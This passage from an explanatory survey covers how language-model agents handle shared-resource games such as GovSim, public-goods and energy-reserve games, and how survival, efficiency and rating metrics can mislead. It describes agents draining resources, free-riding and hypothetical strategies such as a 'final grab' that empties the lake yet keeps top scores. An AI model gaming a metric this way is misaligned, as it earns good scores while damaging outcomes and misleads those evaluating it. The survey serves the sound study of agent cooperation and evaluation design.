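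To find out why so many groups failed, Piatti and colleagues gave each model four sets of 150 written problems about the same situations. The best predictor of survival time was how often a model chose a sustainable harvest when deciding alone, which accounted for 92% of the variation between models (R² = 0.92). But most of the models survived for about a month, so this result depends heavily on the few that lasted longer. Even the best models chose a sustainable harvest no more than 30% of the time when alone. Piatti and colleagues take this as a sign that the discussions matter, and overuse did increase when they removed the discussions.

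Piatti and colleagues also tested what they call universalization, after an idea in moral philosophy based on the question "What if everybody does that?" In a sentence added to each agent's memory, they warned that stocks would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount. Groups then survived four months longer on average, each agent gained 29 more units, and efficiency rose by 24 percentage points. But the sentence also gives the agents the number that many of them had failed to work out, so the improvement may come as much from having that number as from moral reasoning. When Curvo and colleagues used the same sentence, GPT-4o-mini went from emptying the lake in the first month to a perfect score. Its agents caught exactly 120 tons each over the year, or 10 a month, as one would expect if they treated the stated limit as a target.

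### Reproductions and newer models

Curvo and colleagues tested twelve models on the fishing version, with three runs each for the models from the original study. GPT-4o, GPT-4-turbo and DeepSeek-V3, an open Chinese model, survived all twelve months in every run. The other nine emptied the lake within two months. This broadly confirms the original finding, but three successes in three runs are compatible with a true survival rate as low as about 30%.

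Survival rates also fail to distinguish the three successful models, whose results were quite different. GPT-4-turbo had an efficiency of 100% and DeepSeek-V3 99.5%, while GPT-4o, whose agents caught about 6 tons a month each, had 59.4%. When the group translated the instructions into Japanese, DeepSeek-V3 again survived for twelve months, but its efficiency fell to 71.5%. GPT-4o's efficiency rose to 72.8%, although it lasted only eleven months.

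Changing the story made a bigger difference. Curvo and colleagues wrote a mathematically equivalent version in which housemates have to remove rubbish before it makes their home unlivable. Of the eleven models they tried in both versions, three survived every fishing run and eight survived every rubbish run. The agents in the rubbish version also talked about taking turns, which those in the fishing version never did. Curvo and colleagues suggest that the models, like people, may try harder to avoid a loss than to make a gain. A model that fails the fishing version may still understand shared resources.

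Newer studies include reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. In a second reproduction, van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, found that such models did better in GovSim than general-purpose models of similar size but used more computing power. They tested models including DeepSeek-R1 and a smaller model derived from it. They also found that older models needed the limits stated explicitly, while newer ones coped better when the limits were only implied.

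GovSim gives its agents information about how the stock regrows. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) withheld this kind of information, so its agents had to learn from results how fishing effort affected their catch and the stock. Each agent also consumed a fixed amount of food each round, and a run ended when the first agent starved, even if the lake was full, so fishing too little could end a run just as overfishing could.

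When the fish regrew quickly, DeepSeek-R1 often reached the 50-round maximum, while GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 levelled off at around 30 rounds. R1 adjusted its target early and later raised it cautiously. GPT-4o hardly changed its target. When the fish regrew slowly, R1 had no such lead, and only GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B differed significantly from each other. With ten runs per condition, Gupta and colleagues could have missed smaller differences.

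Better reasoning doesn't always make a shared resource last longer. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) tested eleven models, including GPT-5 and o3, in groups where some agents had power over others. Like the original GovSim study, it compared how long the resource lasted with the models' scores on written problems. GPT-4o and o3 did well on both. But o4-mini, also a reasoning model, and the older GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B got nearly everything right on several kinds of problem, and their resources still ran out sooner. The two measures may have been closely related in 2024 because many models then couldn't do the calculations. Once most models can, something else must explain the differences in how long the resource lasts.

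One possible factor is the reasoning instructions in the prompt. *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning prompts in GovSim without discussion. With one prompt, each agent had to predict what the others would do and respond to that. This tends to go wrong among copies of the same model, because they all make the same prediction and react in the same way. With another, each agent had to work out a division of labour from the situation and then do the part its role implied. Total gain was 207 with the first prompt and 400 with the second.

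In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) tested some of the newest models in a harsher version of the fishery. Each agent needs seven tons per round. If it catches less, it draws on its savings, and if those run out, it leaves the game for good. In half of the main conditions, the agents can also write laws as short computer programs and vote on them. A law might limit catches, move fish from one agent to another, or expel a member. Rehm ran eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Mistral Large 3, five times in each condition.

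| Lake | Lasted to the end, without laws | Lasted to the end, with laws | Also nobody starved, without laws | Also nobody starved, with laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds 100 tons throughout | 72.5% | 85.0% | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Shrinks to 65 tons | 20.0% | 22.5% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Shrinks to 56 tons | 20.0% | 25.0% | 0% | 2.5% |

The figure most comparable to the old survival rate is the 72.5% in the first row, an average over eight models, several of them small. The best single model in 2024 reached 53.3%. The higher figure isn't clear evidence of progress, because the games differ. Rehm's agents only fish, which was the easiest of the three original versions, and an agent that starves stops fishing, which gives the lake a chance to recover.

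The benefit of laws is also uncertain. In games with a full-sized lake, the rise from 52.5% to 75% has a p-value of 0.035, or 0.21 after correction for Rehm's six comparisons. In the last row of the table, the lake can eventually supply only 28 tons per round, but the five agents together need 35, so they can't all live on fishing alone. A group can still get full marks there by expelling members, because Rehm's main measure counts starvation but not expulsions, which are recorded separately.

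Neither Rehm nor *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* tested the strongest models of 2026, so their results don't establish how well those models would manage a shared resource.

### Contributing instead of harvesting

In a public-goods game, agents add to a common pot instead of taking from one. Each agent gets some tokens per round and can contribute any number of them. The program multiplies the pot by more than one but less than the number of agents, then divides it equally, so each contribution raises the group's total but returns less to the contributor than it put in. In the standard game the pot starts empty every round, so there is no stock to run out, and researchers measure contributions and payoffs instead of survival time.

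*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita et al., 2025) added a choice to this game by letting agents join or stay out of an arrangement in which members punished free-riders. Conventional models overwhelmingly joined, which helped reduce free-riding. Most of the reasoning models tended to stay out and free-rode more. They also earned lower payoffs, both individually and as a group, so their behaviour failed even by selfish standards.

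In the fishery experiments, stronger reasoning mostly went with better results. DeepSeek-R1 did well in the experiments by van Erven and colleagues and by Gupta and colleagues, and Rehm found that switching on extended reasoning helped the same models. In games with laws on the lake that shrinks to 56 tons, the group lasted and nobody starved in 1 of 40 games without extended reasoning and 11 of 40 with it. Rehm notes that this conflicts with earlier reports that stronger reasoners cooperate less. However, all 11 groups had reduced their membership, which is an unusual form of cooperation. None of the three studies used a public-goods game, so they limit how far the free-riding result extends but don't refute it.

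The temptation to free-ride exists in GovSim too. If one agent takes 11 tons from a full lake instead of 10, the stock regrows to only 98 tons, and the group has to take 48 the next month instead of 50 to refill it. If the agents share that reduction equally, each loses 0.4 tons, so the overfisher is still 0.6 tons ahead. But a GovSim agent first has to work out what the limit is, and many weaker models empty the lake before such a small advantage could matter. A public-goods game requires much less working out, and a little arithmetic shows that an agent earns more by keeping its tokens. Reasoning might therefore help in a fishery by preventing mistakes but reduce cooperation in a public-goods game by making the temptation clearer. This is only a guess, and a proper test would put the same models through both games with extended reasoning switched on and off.

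## What does a high score mean when the shared pool stayed nearly flat, and when it collapsed?

An agent in a shared-resource game can earn a good score by looking after the stock or by stripping it. GovSim's measures pick up some of the difference but not all of it. The gaps are easiest to find with invented runs, where every catch is known. (The pool here is the resource itself. The pool of rivals that an agent is ranked against can also be flat or collapse, which is a separate problem.)

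### Six groups, six lakes

Suppose six groups of five agents each play GovSim's fishing game for up to twelve months, starting with a full lake of 100 tons.

| Group | Catch per agent | Stock at start of month | Stock after last harvest | Gain per agent | Efficiency | Equality | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full use | 10 every month | Always 100 | 50 | 120 | 100% | 100% | 12 months |
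| Timid | 2 every month | Always 100 | 90 | 24 | 20% | 100% | 12 months |
| Rush | 20 in month 1 | 100, then 0 | 0 | 20 | 16.7% | 100% | 1 month |
| Raid | One takes 60 and four take 10 in month 1 | 100, then 0 | 0 | 60 for one, 10 for the others | 16.7% | 60% | 1 month |
| Run-down | 16 in month 1, then 4 | 100, then always 40 | 20 | 60 | 50% | 100% | 12 months |
| Final grab | 10 for eleven months, then 20 | Always 100 | 0 | 130 | 100% (capped) | 100% | 12 months |

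The run-down group takes 80 tons in the first month, and the remaining 20 regrow to 40. From then on the group takes 20 tons a month and leaves 20, so the lake keeps returning to 40. In the raid, four agents behave as they would in the full-use group, but the fifth takes everything else.

### When the stock stays flat

In four of these lakes, the stock at the start of each month stays steady for nearly the whole year, yet the gains range from 24 to 130 tons per agent. Part of the reason is the 100-ton cap. If the lake is full, the group can take up to 50 tons and the lake will be full again next month. A stock that starts every month at 100 tons is therefore consistent with any yearly catch from 0 to 600 tons, or more if the agents empty the lake at the end.

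When the stock is below the cap, it stays level only if the group catches exactly the sustainable limit, so a lake that stays at 40 tons must be yielding 20 tons a month. By that standard, the agents who ran the lake down behave perfectly from the second month on, but the lake never recovers from their one bad month. If they had caught nothing in month 2, the stock would have reached 80 tons. Catching 30 tons in month 3 would then have left 50, enough to refill the lake, and the group could have caught 50 tons a month for the rest of the year. By giving up four tons each in month 2, the agents would have ended with 112 tons each instead of 60.

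GovSim's usual measures are nearly the same for this group and a cautious one. If each agent took 5 tons a month from a full lake, the gain would again be 60, with 50% efficiency, 100% equality and twelve months' survival. Only over-usage would differ, at 0% for the cautious group and 8.3% for this one, if the program counts every catch above an equal share of the sustainable limit.

In the reproduction by Curvo and colleagues, the GPT-4o agents that caught only about 6 tons a month each had an over-usage of zero. On the same assumption about the program, the lake must have stayed full, so the agents caught little because they were cautious rather than because they had depleted the lake. Piatti and colleagues also noticed caution in the discussions, where some models, including GPT-4-turbo, argued for lower limits than the lake required.

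An average over several runs can also be a middling figure that matches none of them. Claude-3 Opus had an average gain of 58.5 in the original study, close to the 60 of the run-down group, but it survived in only seven of 15 runs. If those seven had been perfect and the other eight had emptied the pool at once, the average would have been 66.7. The published 95% interval of plus or minus 22 suggests that the runs differed widely. By comparison, Curvo and colleagues' three GPT-4o runs had a standard deviation of 0.6.

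### When it collapses

The rush and the raid have the same survival time, efficiency and average gain of 20 tons. GovSim normally reports gain as an average over agents, so the results don't show the raider's 60 tons, and the equality score is the main sign that anything unusual happened.

A raider doesn't even have to calculate how much to take. When the agents ask for more than the lake holds, GovSim hands out the fish one unit at a time to randomly chosen agents whose requests are not yet filled. An agent that asks for all 100 tons while the four others ask for 10 each will get about 60.

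Whether the raider's 60 tons is a high score depends on the comparison. It is six times what each of the other four agents got and three times what anyone got in the rush, but half of what each agent in the full-use group earned. The full-use agents had each caught 60 tons by the end of month 6. All five run-down agents also earned 60 tons each, and their lake still had fish at the end. A ranking by individual gains would place the raider and a run-down agent equally.

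Piatti and colleagues added a greedy newcomer to groups of four GPT-4o agents that had fished together for three months. They told the newcomer to maximise its own profit and gave it no concern for the others. The survival rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3%, average gain from 66.0 to 34.8, and equality from 94.4% to 71.7%. In one run, the newcomer took a large catch at first and then cut back after the others talked to it, so a greedy first move doesn't always end in collapse.

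The final grab is harder to detect. Survival time is the last month in which the stock is above 5 tons, and the stock is 100 tons at the start of month 12, so a group that empties it that month counts as surviving all twelve. The published results fit this reading, because groups that emptied the resource in the first month have a survival time of 1, not 0. Efficiency doesn't reflect the extra 50 tons either, because GovSim caps it at 100%. The extra tons do raise the gain to 130, above the 120 that a full lake can supply sustainably.

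A single agent can do better still. Suppose everyone takes 10 tons a month until the last month, when one agent takes 60 and the others take 10 again. That agent finishes with 170 tons, the highest individual gain mentioned so far, and the others have 120 each. The group survives all twelve months with 100% efficiency and about 94% equality, roughly GPT-4o's average equality in the original study. A reader couldn't tell from those three figures that the lake is empty.

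It's debatable whether a final grab is a failure. Nobody can use the fish after the game ends, so in a strict sense the group that leaves 50 tons behind has wasted them. But the fishing rules include no end date, and each agent is supposed to optimise its income "over many months". An agent that empties the lake in December has either guessed when the game ends or made a mistake that would have reduced its later income if the game had continued.

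### Before or after the harvest?

Piatti and colleagues plot the stock at the start of each month, while Curvo and colleagues plot it after the harvest. The same full-use lake would appear as a line at 100 in the first paper and at 50 in the second, and a reader comparing them could easily conclude that the group in the second paper had lost half its fish.

Readings taken only before or only after each harvest can miss changes in the stock. At the start of the month, the full-use, timid and final-grab lakes all have twelve readings of 100. After the harvest, the full-use lake always holds 50 tons and the timid lake 90, while the final-grab lake holds 50 until the last month, when it drops to 0. But after-harvest readings miss the decline of the run-down lake, which holds 20 tons after every harvest, including the first, while its start-of-month stock falls from 100 to 40. A study should therefore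 state when it took its readings, and preferably give readings from both times.

The stock after the final harvest, the group's total catch without a cap, and equality are together enough to separate all six groups. They also separate the run-down group from the cautious one that took 5 tons each, since both catch 300 tons but the run-down group leaves 20 tons in the lake and the cautious one leaves 75. If a study lists every agent's gain, it doesn't need to report total catch and equality separately. The full monthly series is better still, because a group could run the lake down for most of the year and let it recover at the end.

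A single figure leaves out most of this. In their abstract, Yuan and colleagues report only total gain for GovSim. If the 400 they give for their better prompt is a total for five agents under the original rules, a group could reach it by taking 33 tons a month all year, or by taking 50 a month for six months and emptying the lake in the seventh. The weighted score in *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* can rank a group that damaged its lake above one that didn't. It gives survival time, survival rate and over-usage a quarter of the weight each, and gain and equality an eighth each. With every measure scaled from 0 to 1, the timid group would get 0.90 and the run-down group 0.92.

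### Measuring the distance from a sustainable path

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Draining the Energy Commons*, built a game in which the main measure is the damage itself. Four copies of one model act as "prosumers", who both produce and consume electricity. By day, an agent can store surplus energy in its own battery or give it to a shared reserve. At night, it can switch off some of its flexible demand, use its battery, and ask the reserve for the rest. If the reserve runs short, every agent gets the same fraction of its request and buys the remainder from the grid. The instructions tell each agent to keep its own electricity running. They warn that heavy use can reduce what the reserve supplies later, but they don't ask any agent to protect it. The agents can't communicate or see what the others did.

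The reserve holds up to *K* = 60 kilowatt-hours (kWh) when it is in good condition, and it starts half full. If its level is *S*, it regrows by

r × S × (1 − S/K)

per round, where *r* is the regrowth rate. Regrowth is zero when the reserve is empty or full and greatest when it is half full, where it equals rK/4. After using its own surplus, each agent still needs 2.75 kWh a night, so the four need 11 between them. The researchers kept that need fixed and changed only *r*, which moved the greatest possible regrowth from above 11 to below it.

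They then calculated what they call the reserve gap. For each of the 24 rounds, they measured how far the reserve was below half its current capacity at the end of the night, as a fraction of that half, and counted zero if it was at or above half. The gap is the average over all rounds. It is 0 if the reserve never ends a night below half capacity, where it regrows fastest, and 1 if it is empty at the end of every night.

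The same calculation works for GovSim, where the lake also regrows most when the group leaves it half full. The gap would be 0 for the full-use and timid groups, 0.6 for the run-down group, about 0.08 for the final grab, and, if the empty months count, 1 for the rush and the raid. It reflects the slow damage and last-month depletion that survival time misses. It doesn't show under-use or the presence of a raider, so gain and equality are still needed.

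The last two rows of the table give calculated results for purely selfish agents, which are explained below it.

| Average reserve gap | Regrowth up to 13.75 kWh | Up to 11 kWh | Up to 10 kWh | Up to 9.17 kWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0 | 0 | 0.132 | 0.394 |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 0 | 0.005 | 0.241 | 0.455 |
| Grok-4.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.355 | 0.576 |
| Selfish, patient | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
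| Selfish, less patient | 0 | 0 | 0.356 | 0.582 |

For each model, all ten runs in the third column had a larger gap than any of the ten runs in the second. At the lowest regrowth rate, 29 of 30 runs ended a night with the reserve practically empty.

In the first column, the pool stayed steady because it regrew faster than the agents needed to draw on it, so its steadiness is not evidence of restraint. When the pool no longer regrew that fast, the same models with the same instructions drained it. Their good results under abundance therefore did not show that they could manage scarcity.

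The agents needed more than the reserve could supply, but they could have avoided depleting it. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues had a program choose one policy for all four agents to keep the group's electricity service as good as possible over time. The policy set what share of their surplus the agents contributed, how much demand they switched off and how much they requested. Under this policy, the reserve gap was zero at every regrowth rate.

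A second calculation had each agent pursue only its own service. Patient agents, which gave each round 95% of the weight of the round before, valued service ten rounds ahead about 60% as much as service now, and they also preserved the reserve. Less patient agents, which used a weight of 90%, valued service ten rounds ahead about 35% as much, and they drained the reserve about as badly as Grok did. Selfishness alone therefore doesn't explain the result, and the models' groups behaved more like the less patient agents. The researchers don't infer that the models actually discount the future at this rate, because poor planning, a weak grasp of how the reserve regrows, or failure to coordinate could all drain the reserve in the same way.

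At the lowest regrowth rate, a higher reasoning effort setting cut Gemini's gap from 0.455 to 0.102 but made no significant difference to the other two models. The agents couldn't communicate, which may make the task harder than GovSim, where discussion reduced overuse. The study therefore doesn't establish that groups allowed to talk would also drain the reserve.

### Steady results from habit

A resource can also stay safe because agents repeat a convenient number. When every player is a copy of the same model, the records may be identical whether the agents adjust to their situation or follow a fixed rule. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish the two using a game in which the group has to fill a pool rather than preserve one.

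Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into the pool and then learns what the others put in. If the pool reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left. If it doesn't, a catastrophe wipes out all savings with probability *p*. Splitting the target equally costs each player 20 units and leaves 20 for certain. If nobody contributes, each player keeps 40 with probability 1 − *p*, for an average of 40 × (1 − *p*). These payoffs are equal at *p* = 0.5. The group does best by giving nothing when *p* is lower than that and by reaching exactly 120 when it is higher.

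The researchers ran 3,950 games with five models. These are the results when six copies of a model played together at eleven levels of risk, from zero to certainty:

| Model | Units given per player at zero risk | Games reaching the target | Average payoff per player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 98% | 18.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 100% | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0 | 70% | 19.2 |
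| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 2% | 10.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 100% | 5.0 |
| Best possible for the group | 0 | – | 25.5 |

Gemini and Grok both reached the target every time, but Gemini's players kept four times as much. Grok's players went on contributing after the pool was full. Qwen's groups failed because almost all of their players gave 2 units a round and then nothing in the last round, a pattern that resembles the final grab. Every group that failed this way would have reached the target if each player had repeated its previous move in the last round.

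When the risk of catastrophe is zero, a contribution benefits nobody. Four of the five models contributed anyway, and gave about as much as they did at other risks. GPT-5.6 Luna gave nothing at zero risk, but it too gave about 20 units at every positive risk, whether 10% or 90%. In the original experiment with people, groups reached the target in half of the games at 90% risk and in none at 10%. When the researchers separately asked the models which strategy earned more, several could work out the answer and changed it as the risk changed, but they kept contributing the same amount.

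One can fairly object to calling this a habit, because the standard prompt told players that the group "must" reach its target and never stated what each player was supposed to want. An agent that treats reaching the target as its job has good reason to contribute whatever the risk. Neutral wording made little difference, but when Huynh and colleagues added that only the player's own cash mattered, Claude's contribution at zero risk fell to 0.3 units and Gemini's to 1.4. Both still gave about 20 units at a risk of 10%. With that instruction, only GPT-5.6 Luna gave much less at low risk than at high risk (7.7 units against 20.1). A player who strongly fears losing everything might also contribute at 10%, so the zero-risk games are clearer evidence.

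The models did respond to their partners, so the study's title is a little too strong. Huynh and colleagues had each model play with five simple programs that always gave 0, 2 or 4 units, or copied the group. When the programs gave fixed amounts, the type of partner explained 69% to 92% of the variation in contributions for every model except Grok, while risk explained at most 5%. Risk would have explained half of the variation for a player who always chose the most profitable reply. Once generous partners had filled the pool, Gemini stopped contributing, but Grok gave another 16.2 units on average. The models played optimally in only 186 of 1,000 such games, and in all 186 the best move happened to be an equal share.

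The steady results came mostly from players paying a fixed amount, with some simple adjustments to their partners and very little adjustment to the stakes. This works as long as the equal share is the right amount and everyone pays it. When one Qwen player joined five Gemini players, the group reached the target in 11 of 30 games, because the exact split left nothing to cover a missed payment.

GovSim has a similar convenient number, 10 tons per agent each month. In Curvo and colleagues' reproduction, GPT-4-turbo's agents caught exactly 120 tons each over 12 months. Ideal management would produce that total, but so would a fixed rule of taking 10 tons a month. Piatti and colleagues suggest future experiments in which the resource suddenly shrinks or regrows at a different rate. If the stock shrank, agents that had only learned to take 10 tons would overfish, while agents that were tracking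 the stock would take less.

### Is survival enough when the concern is safety?

Piatti and colleagues describe the trade-off in their benchmark as between using the resource, which earns reward, and preserving it, which they equate with safety. If safety is all that matters, one could argue that survival is the only column in the table worth reading, since the rest are about profit. This argument has considerable merit. The timid group forgoes 480 tons of fish but can catch more next year, while the rush group can't get its lake back, and a high gain shouldn't compensate for an irreversible loss.

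But survival time is a poor measure even of safety. A group that empties the lake in the final grab still gets the maximum score. Survival time also doesn't show how close a group is to collapse. If each agent in the run-down group took four tons more than usual in one month, the lake would be empty. The same mistake in the full-use group would leave 30 tons, which would regrow to 60.

Survival also measures whether the lake lasts, but people who worry about safety usually care about those who depend on it. In the harsher fishery that Rehm built, where every agent needs seven tons a round, the timid group would starve beside a full lake once its savings ran out. In the actual experiments on the full-sized lake, at least one agent starved in eight of the 29 groups that lasted to the end without laws, and in four of the 34 that lasted with them. Efficiency can mislead too. A group that took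 exactly the 35 tons it needs out of the 50 available would feed everyone but score only 70%, which might look timid by GovSim's standards.

The length of the test also matters. In the energy game at the lowest regrowth rate, the average reserve fell below half full between rounds 5 and 7 but typically did not run out until rounds 14 to 20. Between 93% and 99% of the electricity that agents had to buy from the grid was bought in the second half of the game. Most of these groups would have passed a twelve-round test that checked only whether the reserve had survived.

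## What does a rank mean when the rivals are nearly equal, or when most of them fail or play alike?

A rank leaves out even more about a shared lake than GovSim's averages do. If a program compares agents only within their own group, the full-use and rush groups both produce only ties, although one caught six times as much as the other. The raider, which emptied its lake, beats all four neighbours.

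Relative scores are still popular because they don't require anyone to decide in advance what a good payoff is. But they need an opponent pool, which is the set of agents, people or past results that a program compares an agent with. The same rank can mean very different things in different pools.

### From results to ratings

The Elo scale writes an agent's Bradley–Terry strength as a power of ten, γ = 10^(E/400), where *E* is its rating. The win formula γᵢ / (γᵢ + γⱼ) then becomes

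chance that *i* beats *j* = 1 / (1 + 10^((Eⱼ − Eᵢ)/400))

| Rating lead | Predicted share of wins |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 20 | 52.9% |
| 70 | 59.9% |
| 200 | 76.0% |
| 400 | 90.9% |

Only the difference between two ratings matters. Adding 1,000 points to everybody's rating changes no prediction, so researchers fix the average by convention.

A program adjusts the ratings until the formula predicts as many wins for each agent as the agent actually had, counting a tie as half a win. An agent that lost every game would then get a rating of minus infinity, so many teams add a small penalty that pulls ratings towards the average.

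The older method, familiar from chess, updates both players' ratings after each game, so the final ratings depend on the order of the games. *SOCIALGYM* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) uses the Bradley–Terry fit partly for this reason, and sets the average rating at 1000. Ten language models played its 22 social games, from rock-paper-scissors to Werewolves, in a tournament of 4,588 runs.

### From finishing orders to pairs

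A program that splits the finishing order of *n* players into pairs produces n(n − 1)/2 of them, so a three-player game gives three pairs and a seven-player game of Diplomacy gives 21. In the seven-player game, the winner would get six wins, the runner-up five wins and one loss, and so on down to the last player, who would get six losses.

One blunder can change several of those 21 results at once, so they provide less evidence than 21 separate games would. In the board-game tournament, Zhang and colleagues give each pairwise result from a three-player match half weight, and they estimate uncertainty by resampling whole matches. Twelve agents played ten German-style strategy games, such as Azul and Splendor, with 48 matches per game. Each agent played 12 matches of each game, giving it 24 comparisons with opponents per game. The players compete for shared resources without talking, so the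 tournament tests competition but not negotiation in words.

Splitting a finishing order into pairs discards the margins. Duffy and colleagues keep them by scoring each Diplomacy player directly:

score = last year alive + supply centres held + years left, if the player won

Supply centres are the territories that support armies. A player wins by holding 18 of the 34, and the benchmark games stop in 1925. France scores 1910 if it is eliminated in 1910, 1925 + 12 = 1937 if it survives with 12 centres, and 1925 + 18 + 10 = 1953 if it wins in 1915 with 18 centres.

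Duffy and colleagues don't calculate pairwise ratings, and their design would provide little information for such ratings. The model under test always faces six copies of Devstral-Small, so 15 of the 21 pairs of players would compare one copy with another, and the other six would compare the tested model with Devstral-Small. The ratings would rank models by how well they do against one small model, which the direct score already does.

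In mixed-motive games, pairwise scoring changes which choices are best for an agent. In one of SocialGym's games, two players divide ten tokens in each of ten rounds, taking turns to propose the split. The player with more tokens at the end wins. If the responder rejects a split, neither player gets anything that round. A responder who accepts four tokens falls two behind, because the proposer gets six. Rejecting the offer means giving up four tokens, but it leaves the gap unchanged.

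GPT-5-mini accepted 81% of offers below half and won 56% of its games, while GPT-4o accepted 22% and won 76%. GPT-5-mini's choices were sensible by the standard of the deal games, where four tokens are better than none, but the pairwise score rewarded the model that turned down more deals.

A public-goods game has the same problem, because a free-rider always ends up ahead of the contributors in its own group. He et al. leave that game and three other cooperation and coordination games out of their ratings and instead report the share of pairs each model won. They note that this share still doesn't measure how often the group succeeded.

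### When the ratings are nearly flat

In a rating based on the five SocialGym games that involve negotiation, GPT-5-mini leads with 1107 and the other nine models lie between 976 and 1003. The largest gap among the nine, 27 points, predicts a win rate of 53.9% for the higher-rated model. Such close ratings can mean that the nine models negotiate about equally well, but they can also have other causes.

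One reason ratings can be close is a shortage of games, since it takes about 1,100 to distinguish a win rate of 52.9% from 50% with 95% confidence. The penalty also pulls ratings closer together when there are few results. He and colleagues note that their ratings for single games, with 54 to 90 runs per model, stay closer to 1000 than the overall ratings do.

Two models can also have nearly equal ratings because their strengths in different games cancel out. In the negotiation rating, GPT-4o has 998 points and Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest model in the tournament, has 996. But in the two games where players form alliances and vote one another out, GPT-4o leads 1013 to 944. Qwen3-1.7B makes up the difference in other games, notably Sheriff of Nottingham, a game of smuggling and bribes in which it came first out of ten.

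A third possibility is a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time, and every pair plays equally often.

| Agent | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Wins overall | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 40% | 50% | 1500 |
| B | 40% | – | 60% | 50% | 1500 |
| C | 60% | 40% | – | 50% | 1500 |

Suppose three agents play each other equally often, and A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each in 60% of their games. Each agent wins half of its games overall, so a rating model gives all three the same rating and predicts 50% for every match, which is off by ten percentage points. If A and B were the only players, A's 60% win rate would put it about 70 points ahead of B on the Elo scale. Playing more games would not correct the predictions, because a single number per agent cannot represent a cycle.

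The schedule can turn a cycle into a ranking. If A and B play each other twice as often as the other pairs, A gets more games against the opponent it usually beats. A's rating rises to about 14 points above C's, although C still beats A 60% of the time, and B's rating falls to about 14 points below C's.

Ratings can also be nearly equal because skill makes little difference in the game. He et al. added a scripted player that picks legal moves at random, fixed its rating at 1000 and fitted the models' ratings relative to it. In games with hidden roles, such as Werewolves, the median model rated 205 points above the random player. Simple matrix games include rock-paper-scissors, where nobody can beat a random player by much in the long run. In these games the median model rated only 10 points above the random player, which predicts a win rate of 51.4%.

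A reference player like this helps show whether a closely matched group is good or bad. Two models, Gemma3-12B and Qwen2.5-3B, were 97 and 68 points below the random player in the matrix games, which their ratings against each other would not have shown. He and colleagues caution, though, that the random player's results depend on how it chooses among the legal moves and on which other players are in the game.

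### When most rivals fail or play alike

A single very weak agent can shift the other agents' ratings. In the board-game tournament, an agent built on Qwen3.7-Plus lost all 24 of its comparisons at Century: Spice Road, a trading game, and was rated 591. Because Zhang and colleagues centre the ratings at 1500, the other eleven agents averaged 1583. Two agents that finished ahead of half of their opponents in that game were rated 1551 and 1613. At Splendor, where no agent did so badly, the three agents that also finished ahead of half were rated 1493, 1500 and 1502.

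So a rating of 1550 at Century is below the average of the agents that could play it reasonably well. The 591 rating is also somewhat arbitrary, because with no wins to balance the losses, only the penalty keeps it from falling further. A weaker penalty would have made it lower.

If most of the pool fails, even the order of finish may reveal little about bargaining. Some rivals fail because they can't produce a legal move. In the Diplomacy benchmark, the game engine rejected between 6% and 14% of the tested models' orders. If retries also fail, the unit stays where it is. In SocialGym, a reply that the program cannot read counts as no action. The program could not use 0.6% of GPT-5-mini's replies and 11.1% of Qwen3-1.7B's as written, although most of these came from one card-trading game. An agent that beats such rivals has shown that it can follow a format, but not necessarily that it can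 negotiate well.

In other pools, most models share a habit that a simple strategy can exploit. In SocialGym's version of Sheriff of Nottingham, merchants declare the contents of a bag and may offer a bribe, and the sheriff decides whether to inspect it. Eight of the ten models smuggled contraband in 62% to 98% of their bags. Qwen3-1.7B hardly ever smuggled, and as sheriff it inspected 84% of the bags that came with a bribe and 79% of the rest. It finished first in this game and last in the overall ratings. It didn't need any skill at judging who was lying to finish first, because inspecting most bags works well when most merchants smuggle, though it would catch nobody if the merchants were honest.

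Diplomacy may have a similar weakness. Duffy and colleagues found that models often ordered their units to hold when they could have moved. Mistral-Small did so in 58.9% of its orders, and prompts that strongly urged attacking cut this to 24.1%. With the same kind of prompt, Devstral-Small won nine of ten games as France, up from three. If the benchmark's six opponents are as passive as Mistral-Small was, a model could score well just by attacking, and the benchmark wouldn't test how it copes with neighbours that attack first.

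Entering a few simple programs alongside the models helps show what a rank means. Zhang and colleagues tried three, each in six matches per game against the language-model agents. One chose moves at random and finished ahead of its opponents in only 0.8% of comparisons, so the agents as a group were playing better than random. The second, which followed simple rules, beat half of its opponents at Splendor and none in four other games. The third, a search program that simulates possible continuations before each move, won 83% of its comparisons at Brass: Birmingham and none at Wingspan. These figures are rough because there were so few matches, but they suggest that a high rank among the models means less in some games than in others.

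### Scoring by percentile

A benchmark can compare an agent's payoff with what others got in the same position, rather than with what other players at the same table got. The GLEE (Games in Language-based Economic Environments) competition did this in August 2026. Entrants ran their agents live against other agents and people in bargaining, negotiation and persuasion games (*GLEE Competition*, ACL 2026). All the games have two players, but the method isn't limited to two.

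The program finds the percentile *q* of the agent's payoff among results from the same role in the same version of the game, adjusted for the strength of the opponent. According to *How Behavioral Structure Shapes Agent Strategy in Language-Based Economic Games* (2026), it then converts the percentile into points:

game rating = 2000 + 8000 × (q − 0.5)

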